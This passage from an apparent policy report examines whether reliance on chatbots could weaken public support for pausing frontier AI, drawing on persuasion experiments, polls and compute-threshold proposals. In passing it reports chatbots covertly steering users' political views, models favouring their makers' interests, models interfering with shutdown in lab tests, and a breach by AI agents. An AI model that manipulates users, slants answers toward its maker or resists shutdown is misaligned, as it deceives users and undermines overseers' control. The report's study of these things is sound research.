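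Longer exposure does not necessarily have a larger effect. In another experiment, 52 people spent five days chatting with an AI as they would with a friend. They came to see the technology as more empathetic, but their general attitudes to AI did not change.

Information can push opinion in the opposite direction from use. Haslberger and colleagues cite an earlier Spanish experiment in which learning about the risks that technology posed to jobs increased support for slowing technological change. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, registered a survey experiment that could compare the two influences more directly. Some participants in low- and middle-income countries would get a tutorial on using AI, others would read about job losses, privacy or other issues, and all would say how much they wanted their government to regulate AI. But the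 tutorial doesn't require participants to use AI, so the experiment would not measure the effect of use itself.

### Being managed by AI

A larger field experiment, begun in February 2023, randomised a different kind of contact with AI. Researchers hired more than 1,500 American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers learned that either an algorithm or a member of the human resources team had judged their suitability for a task paying $3. Some got that task and the rest got a $1 task described as less demanding, though everyone did the same work.

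Four to seven days later, in a survey that seemed to come from another employer, the researchers asked the workers whether governments should use algorithms for decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. Having an algorithm as a boss did not measurably change their answers, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one. The workers had certainly noticed the algorithm, since those who had one as a boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, and several complained that it could not know how well they would do.

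The experts' comments that the workers rated had more influence. Some workers rated comments about AI, and others rated comments about fashion. Those who read mostly favourable comments about AI became more supportive of its use in government, including workers who had been sceptical. Favourable comments raised support by 12 percentage points for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and unfavourable comments lowered it by eight.

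The experiment provides little evidence about dependence because being managed by AI is very different from using a chatbot. A ChatGPT user chooses when to ask for help and can ignore the answer, while a worker doesn't choose the algorithm, gets no help from it and would lose nothing if the company scrapped it. The experiment's questions also concerned where governments should use AI, which someone could answer without having any view on how fast companies should develop it. It does show that people can have a vivid experience with AI and draw no political conclusion from it. As more employers use AI to assign work, many people will also experience being managed by it, which is less welcome than using a chatbot.

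### Persuasion in a single conversation

Chatbots could also change opinions through argument. In principle, a company facing a bill to pause training could instruct its chatbot to argue against the bill to hundreds of millions of people.

Chatbots can change people's views in political conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the best-known models moved people's agreement by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

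The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would be a particular problem in a debate where few voters can check claims about training runs. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than a point.

The effect on national opinion depends on how many people have such a conversation. If one adult in twenty discussed a pause with a chatbot that argued against it, and each person's agreement with a pause fell by 10 points, the national average would fall by half a point. A month later, it would still be about 0.2 points lower.

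### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company might hope to reach more people by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Before the experiment began, participants spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot platform that the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some had an ordinary chatbot and others had one secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

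The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about work, money and AI. Even so, only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the chatbot argued, or about one percentage point on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. That is too small to distinguish from no change. At the end, some of the people with an ordinary chatbot also had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the same proposal.

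Rare exposure explains only part of the difference. The researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among people who encountered the hidden arguments. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open attempt. People likely to encounter the arguments more often were no more persuaded than others.

The persuasive chatbot was subtle, but people who used it were still somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. That would worry a company whose customers can switch to a rival in minutes. Arguing more forcefully would probably change more minds, but users and outside auditors would also spot the attempt more easily.

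Velez and colleagues tested only one issue and changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train its model to be more persuasive, and it would have longer than the study's eight weeks to influence users. AI policy might also come up more often than basic income if Congress were debating a pause, since people might ask ChatGPT how the bill would affect ChatGPT. Those users would be starting the kind of conversation in which chatbots are persuasive. A company could also start such conversations openly, much as Uber asked its riders to complain to city governments.

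### What chatbots say about AI and its makers

Chatbots can also influence people without being instructed to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Just over half of the 65 proposals were about chatbots, including how human-like they should be. About 44% of the people who discussed those proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

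The six chatbots, all from different companies, had similar effects. On average, opinion shifted in much the same direction as when members of the public discussed the same proposals with one another and questioned experts. This is somewhat reassuring, because a chatbot biased toward its maker's interests should have stood out. But the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and a company has much more at stake in whether it may train its next model.

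There is some evidence that chatbots are biased on subjects closer to their makers' interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) gives examples of models playing down controversies about the companies that made them. Given a news article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, DeepSeek's own model replied that this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more strictly and that "regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Many people would agree with that principle but might trust it less coming from the company concerned.

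The bias varies between companies' models. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports several models' estimates of the probability that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Three Claude models' estimates were 2.3 to 6.5 points lower when the question mentioned investing in Anthropic than when it named another company. Two GPT models showed no favouritism towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini gave a slightly higher estimate when the question named Google.

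Chatbots may also favour AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models asked for advice on careers, study and investment usually ranked AI first when they recommended it. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. Someone who has heard for years that AI is the best career and investment might be less inclined to support slowing it down, though Trabelsi and colleagues did not measure users' opinions.

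OpenAI instructs its models not to have a political agenda, and Anthropic publishes a score for how even-handedly its models treat opposing sides, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Users can't easily check this, because someone who gets a balanced answer can't see whether another user got a partisan one. Auditors could pose as different kinds of user and ask each chatbot the same questions about a pause in frontier AI development. The answers might not all oppose a pause. Altman and Amodei, the CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both called for a slower pace, so a chatbot that echoed its maker's views could support some kinds of restraint.

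### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would randomly give people access to a chatbot for several months and then ask about specific restraints on AI. The 28-day ChatGPT trial showed that a similar study is feasible over a month, but everyone in it used ChatGPT. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive* proposes a six-month experiment that would include a group without access to the study's chatbot. It covers political attitudes in general, but researchers could add questions on AI policy.

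According to the proposal, some people given a chatbot will hardly use it, and some of those without one will sign up for ChatGPT on their own. Both problems make the groups more alike. If 60% of the first group become regular users, compared with 20% of the second, and regular use lowers support for a restraint by 8 points, the groups will differ in support by only 3.2 points (0.4 × 8).

Detecting so small a difference takes many people. For an 80% chance of finding it, by the usual standard of statistical significance, the number needed in each group is roughly

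15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the share who support the restraint and *d* is the difference between the groups. With *p* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.032, the study needs about 3,700 people in each group. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand could halve that if their earlier answers explained half the variation in their later ones. The six-month proposal envisages 600 to 900 people in total, enough to detect only a much larger effect.

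Participants in such a study would not yet depend on a chatbot, and some never would. Researchers could therefore run a second experiment with daily users, paying a random half of them to stop for a month. The amount each person asked for beforehand would indicate how dependent they were, and their answers during the month would show whether they came to value the chatbot more or found they could manage without it.

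In both experiments, researchers should ask participants separately about a halt to training that leaves existing chatbots running, a safety test before each new model, and a temporary shutdown of all chatbots. They should also ask how dangerous participants think AI is, because users who have become less worried about AI might oppose even limits that don't affect their chatbot.

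## Whether support for slowing AI has fallen as use has grown

Chatbot use has grown quickly since 2023, but published polls show no fall in national support for slowing AI over the same period. On most questions that pollsters have repeated, Americans are at least as worried about AI as they were in 2023. This suggests that dependence is not turning large numbers of people against slowing AI. However, job fears, data centres and security incidents were making people warier of AI, which could have hidden a modest effect of chatbots.

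### Polls on pace

In August 2023, 72% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, preferred to slow down AI development. This result appears in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls from Public Citizen, a consumer group that also wants stricter rules. Pollsters have since asked about the pace of AI development in many other ways. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the exact wording of five questions from 2026, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes an earlier Fox News poll that mentioned China.

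| Date | Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI Policy Institute | Prefer slowing down AI development | 72% |
| December 2025 | Fox News | Develop AI carefully, rather than rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
| January 2026 | Fox News | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| February 2026 | Pew | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| March 2026 | Ipsos | AI development needs to slow down | 66% |
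| September 16–18, 2026 | CBS News/YouGov | Companies should slow down (43%) or stop (12%) | 55% |
| September 24–27, 2026 | Quinnipiac | Companies should slow down (47%) or stop (30%) until safety can be evaluated | 77% |
| September 24–28, 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

These figures can't be read as a trend. Support for slowing down has risen five points since 2023 if the latest figure is Quinnipiac's, but fallen 17 points if it is CBS's. The two polls were only about a week apart. Quinnipiac's question gave respondents a reason to slow down and a point at which development could resume, while CBS's asked only about speed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

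Surveys that ask similar questions can still be hard to compare if they handle unsure respondents differently. The share of all respondents who said AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February survey and 64% in AP-NORC's September survey. Among people with an opinion, it was 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's, which looks like a steep drop. The two comparisons differ because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), while about 1% of AP-NORC's gave none of the three listed answers. Most likely, Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and some people chose it who would otherwise have said the pace was about right.

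Similarly, YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, and three weeks later it found 65% on a slightly different question. The answers to the earlier question add up to 100%, so it probably had no "not sure" option, whereas about 12% gave no opinion on the later one. Excluding those people, the later figure is 74%, and the apparent fall becomes a small rise.

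### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Surveys that repeat the same question are better evidence of change, though most measure worry about AI or support for regulating it, not support for slowing it. The longest series here is Pew's, which *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) extends to June 2026. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By summer 2023, 52% were. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, while chatbot use has continued to spread.

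Shorter series mostly show increases. They come from Fox News, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Extremely or very concerned about AI | 56% in 2023, 63% in December 2025 | 66% in March 2026 |
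| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% in April 2025 | 74% in March 2026 |
| Navigator | AI needs more regulation | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |

Gallup's figures from 2023 to 2025 fit the argument from dependence best. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly gradually rose. People may have become more comfortable with AI as they used it, or the alarm that followed ChatGPT's launch may have been fading regardless of use. The improvement was nearly gone by 2026, when more people than ever were using chatbots.

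Opinion of AI also worsened as use grew in Quinnipiac's polls. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Some of the increase in worry came from people who previously had no opinion, but among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good still rose from 54% to 62%, and the share who thought the government was doing too little rose from 82% to 85%, a change small enough to be chance.

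Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. Outright rejection of AI also rose between the two waves of the Swiss survey.

### What a steady trend could hide

A steady national figure could hide an effect of chatbots if other influences cancelled it out. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots grew by about 16 points between 2024 and early 2026. In the British experiment, a session with ChatGPT lowered the share who saw AI as a serious threat by about 10 points. If worry had fallen by as much among new chatbot users in the United States, the national figure would have dropped by only 1.6 points (0.16 × 10). Pew's June survey alone had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so an effect of that size would be very hard to detect even if nothing else had changed.

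The trend is better evidence against a large effect. Pew found that national worry rose by one point between 2024 and 2026. If chatbots lowered it by 10 points over that period, other influences must have raised it by 11, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Chatbots would also have had to lower worry by more than 60 points among new users, though that figure leaves out people who already used chatbots in 2024 and have since come to rely on them more.

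Some of those other influences show up in the polls. McClain and Park report that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Data centres have also given people a local reason to dislike the industry. In March, 65% of respondents told Quinnipiac University that they opposed having one in their community. Of those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, concerns that have little to do with whether they would miss a chatbot.

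Comparing age groups removes some of these national influences, because all age groups see much of the same news. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots the most, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots much less, it stayed at 59%. If use reduced worry, worry should have risen least among the under-30s. About a sixth of the under-30 group was replaced over those two years as people aged in and out, too few to plausibly explain a 16-point rise.

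Young adults still seem less interested in slowing AI down. In YouGov's early May poll, 64% of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of those 65 and over. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar divide in a Fox News poll that month, in which 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. Young people could be keener on AI's progress because they rely on it, or because they tend to be keener on new technology.

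One exception is people aged 50 to 64, among whom concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. This drop would fit the argument from dependence if many of them had started using chatbots. Pollsters could check this by publishing the trend separately for users and non-users in each age group, though people who started or stopped using chatbots between polls would complicate the comparison.

### After the July breach and the September calls

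YouGov's polls for The Economist come closest to measuring opinion before and after the summer's events. YouGov appears to have kept its question about whether AI was "advancing too quickly" the same from late May to October, but the October figures cover registered voters, while the earlier ones cover all adult citizens.

| Dates in 2026 | All | All, without those who were unsure | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
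|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 29–June 1 | 65% | 74% | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| July 25–27 | 63% | 71% | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| October 2–5 | 71% | 76% | 82% | 74% | 59% |

The YouGov poll that began four days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach shows no jump in concern about the pace of AI. Many people may not have heard about the breach yet, and others may not have seen what an attack on a platform for AI developers had to do with them.

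By early October, the share had risen by eight points. Part of the rise may come from the switch to registered voters, who were less often unsure. Without unsure respondents, the rise is between five and six points, only slightly more than the margin of error for a change between the two polls.

There was other AI news in those months besides the breach. Hendrix mentions intrusions by agents from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. The heads of the laboratories called for a slower pace in September, and Trump rejected the idea. Democrats then used Trump's resistance to AI regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign, according to a Washington Post report that Hendrix cites.

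The party figures suggest that this political fight made a difference. Between July and October, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly rose by 14 points among Democrats but by only three among Republicans. The gap between the parties grew from five points in early June to 23 by October. Each party makes up only part of the sample, so a change of less than about eight points could easily be chance, but the Democratic rise is well above that. If the news of the breach had persuaded people on its own, Republicans would probably have moved more.

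People also began to give AI a higher priority. Navigator Research asks Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on most. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, after the breach, and then rose faster, to 16% in September and 21% in October. AI still trailed inflation, which 61% chose.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its summer survey on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If it asked the same respondents the same questions again, it could show more clearly what changed and compare how heavy users and non-users reacted. Heavy users who depended on chatbots might have dismissed the breach, or they might have been more alarmed because they knew what agents could do.

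### What could raise support

An accident that harmed ordinary people would probably have more effect on public opinion than the July breach. About eight in ten adults already think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But in YouGov's poll at the start of June, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. A serious accident could make such warnings more believable to many who now reject them.

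Fear of catastrophe can also rise without a single dramatic event. YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. Over the same three months, the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

Layoffs would make the threat from AI more personal. In Fox News' March poll, 59% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, but only 31% of employed voters were worried about losing their own. Many of the others might change their minds if AI began replacing people they knew. The share of employed adults who told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete had already risen from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026.

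People who are more worried about losing jobs also tend to be more pessimistic about AI. In YouGov's early May poll, 74% of those very worried about losing jobs their families depended on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those not worried at all. Both answers could reflect a generally gloomy outlook, though.

Job fears don't necessarily turn into support for slowing AI. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose seven points, but overall concern rose only one. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose 14 points, but dissatisfaction with the government's regulation of AI rose only five. A worker who expects to be replaced might instead want retraining, a tax on AI companies or time to learn the tools. In the March Ipsos poll that Public Citizen lists, 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% felt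 that people needed to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have agreed with both.

### What could lower support

A medical breakthrough credited to AI would appeal to what people already like most about it. When Navigator asked Americans to pick the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, half chose its potential for health and science, more than chose the economy. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59% expected AI to do more good than harm in medical advances, but only 38% expected the same in their daily lives.

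That enthusiasm doesn't extend to everything AI does in medicine. In the same 2025 poll, 71% were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. When Quinnipiac asked about "health care" instead of "medical advances" a year later, only 43% expected more good than harm. The wording may explain much of that difference, but the results still suggest a cure would change more minds than AI that handled hospital paperwork.

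None of these polls measured support for slowing AI before and after a medical advance, so the size of any effect is unknown. A pause would probably be harder to defend if people expected a cure to come from a future model rather than an existing one.

Fear of falling behind China has had less influence on the public than on politicians. In the 2025 Fox News poll, only two in ten voters preferred rapid development, even though the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for it. In a July 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that just under half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy.

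But these questions did not ask people to imagine that China had pulled ahead. A Chinese model that clearly beat the best American ones, or that China used in a cyberattack, might make the danger of slowing down seem much more real. Such an event could also affect support for some restraints more than others. In a Fox News poll in May, voters were almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. Greater fear of China could make Republicans less willing to accept a national pause that left China free to continue, and their distrust of international rules could make them reluctant to accept a joint one.

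## Whether limits on frontier AI would affect existing chatbots

A limit on frontier AI could make it illegal to run the model behind a chatbot, or it could leave the model legal but make it slower, more expensive or out of date. Campaigners who promise that people will keep their chatbots usually mean that the models will stay legal, while people who doubt the promise are often thinking about speed, price and updates.

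### What each proposal would restrict

Most of the well-known proposals restrict training, but Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two bills that take other approaches. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. He and Representative Greg Casar announced the second bill in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

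| Proposal | What it restricts | Threshold | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training, for at least six months | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Exempt |
| PauseAI's proposal, October 2024 | Training, and deployment without approval | 10²⁵ FLOP, a trillion parameters or abilities beyond GPT-4 | Almost all stay legal, according to PauseAI's FAQ |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None | No mention |
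| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Training, some AI research and large unmonitored groups of chips | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²² | Legal to run, but not to retrain on a large scale |
| Data-centre moratorium, March 2026 | Construction of new data centres | None for training | Legal to run |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development until rules exist | None announced | An agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities |
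| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Use of a new model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days, and models without matching safeguards | Based on ability, with no figure yet | No general limit |

The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause would have ended in late September. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, and the company announced its next major model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November. ChatGPT users would probably have noticed nothing during the pause, though some later models might have arrived a few months late.

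The signatories of the superintelligence statement did not say how governments should carry out the prohibition, so it could lead to many different policies. MIRI offers its agreement as one way to do it. Under that agreement, the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level developers passed years ago, which might surprise a person who signed the statement to stop a machine that does not exist. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

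Amodei's waiting period is the narrowest restriction in the table, because a company could still sell its new model to the public from the first day. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

### Where the wording could reach a current chatbot

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft treaty, would have governments prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a certain threshold. This would directly ban existing models above the threshold, so companies could not serve them and nobody could keep a copy.

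None of the proposals in the table goes that far, but some are ambiguous. PauseAI (2024) wanted an international agency to approve deployments as well as large training runs, and to allow a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. Today's chatbots could stay online if that applied only to new deployments, but if it applied to every deployment, companies would need permission to keep them running, and most current chatbots exceed the GPT-4 standard that PauseAI used. PauseAI (2025) replaced that standard in its headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems", a threshold that rises as models improve. The FAQ's reassurance about existing AI is probably the better guide to what the campaign wants, but a court would apply the wording of the treaty.

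Sanders and Casar's bill is harder to judge because, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), its full text was not yet public when they announced it. The announcement extends the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Researchers have seen some released models interfere with shutdown in laboratory tests, so the ban, read strictly, could cover chatbots people already use. The plan to remove dangerous capabilities suggests that companies would have to alter such a model before they had to delete it. A company that broke the rules could face a "corporate death penalty", and its customers would then lose its chatbot unless someone else took it over.

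Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if they could not control certain risks, and Anthropic had said it would pause scaling or delay new models. These promises were all about future development, which suggests that Sanders is not mainly trying to take away current products. But in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, Mittal asked whether the pause Sanders had earlier called for would stop companies from training a new model, improving an old one or letting programmers alter existing ones. Those three bans would affect users very differently, and Sanders still does not say in the announcement which he wants.

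Amodei's plan could also affect existing products. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as wanting the government to be able to block commercial releases, internal use and training that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". In June, Amodei had compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and said that regulators should be able to reverse a release as well as block it. Aviation regulators do ground aircraft already in service. If regulators withdrew a model, its users would lose it, though the company could usually replace it with an older one the same day.

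MIRI's promise to preserve current AI applications depends on governments acting in time. MIRI thinks governments would need to control inference as well as training if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI development. MIRI wrote this in November 2025, before the July breach by OpenAI's agents and Amodei's warning that AI was speeding up its own development. Neither proves that a current chatbot is too dangerous to run. But if governments wait several more years, they might have to restrict models that people have come to rely on, which an earlier agreement could have stopped companies from training.

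### Laws that set duties without stopping training

The first compute threshold in law required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a milder measure than a limit. President Biden introduced it in an executive order in October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and President Trump later revoked the order.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the models for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, including the computation used for later fine-tuning. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the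 same threshold and similar duties, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. All three laws allow a company that meets these duties to train a model of any size.

The European law nonetheless applies to products that people already use. Companies that had models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. A European could therefore lose access to a chatbot under a law that does not slow training. American customers lost access to two Anthropic models in 2026 because of export controls, which also do not pause training.

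### Which models each threshold would catch

Training computation varies widely among well-known models. MIRI estimates it for DeepSeek-R1 and for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from published numbers, since the model uses 37 billion parameters for each word piece and trained on 14.8 trillion word pieces (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴). The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

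| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

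A ban that covered existing models would apply to all six at a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, three at 10²⁵ and only Grok 4 at 10²⁶. A ban only on new training would apply to none of them, whatever the threshold. Under MIRI's agreement, DeepSeek could keep running V3 indefinitely, but nobody could train another model with as much computation.

The newest ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models are missing from the table because their makers rarely publish how much computation they use for training. These models very likely took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and probably more than 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Three years of fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would give about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A ban on using models above any of the three thresholds would therefore probably take the newest models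 offline.

People would still have chatbots even then. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a gap developers would close in 2.7 years at that rate. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, so by 2025 another developer could plausibly have matched it within the limit. MIRI would let companies train models of this size with approval and using approved methods. If governments approved today's methods, the worst case for most people would be a chatbot roughly as good as the best one available in 2023.

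The same trend explains why some campaigners want thresholds to fall over time. *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposed a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve, but also called for people to have continued access to safe models. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, regulators would have to cut a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A ban on use would make Llama 3.1 illegal after the first cut and GPT-4 after the second, while a ban on training would leave both legal.

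There is little safety reason to apply the lower thresholds to old models. Better algorithms let a developer build a more capable new model with the same computation, but they don't by themselves make a model from 2023 more capable. A legislature that wanted to protect existing chatbots could therefore lower the threshold only for new training.

### Missing upgrades and limits on repairs

Anthropic is already trying a mild slowdown with its own customers. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security can keep up with development. According to Parekh, the pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for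 AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams can still use the model during that time.

These steps leave current Claude models in place, but customers could feel the release pause sooner than the six-week delay in pre-training, because the pause could hold back a model that Anthropic has already finished. Customers might also be more annoyed if they know a better Claude is running inside the company than if it has yet to be trained.

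The delays may be short. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's research will continue in the meantime. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, chatbot users under Amodei's plan would get the same upgrades a few months late.

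MIRI's halt would be far longer, and it would also restrict changes to existing models. A company could keep running a model above the 10²⁴ threshold but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP for further post-training. For a model with 400 billion parameters, by the usual approximation, that is enough to train on about 40 billion word pieces:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁰

That is less than 0.3% of the 15 trillion word pieces in the earlier example of a training run, but it would still allow useful maintenance. A company could fix a bad habit or teach the model about some recent events by training it on a billion word pieces of corrected answers, which would take only 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

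A larger improvement would exceed the limit. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by training it to reason at length before answering. The difference between the two estimates in the table suggests that this took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times MIRI's limit, though the figure is imprecise because both estimates are rounded. Under MIRI's agreement, DeepSeek could have kept V3 polite and fairly current but could not have trained it into R1.

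Better search tools, instructions or filters would slow a chatbot's decline but not stop it. A chatbot used for programming would gradually become less useful as new languages appeared, unless the company trained it on them or let it look them up. If attackers found a weakness that filters could not block and that took too much training to fix, the company might have to retire the model. It could return to an older model but could not train a replacement of the same size.

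### Chips, prices and usage limits

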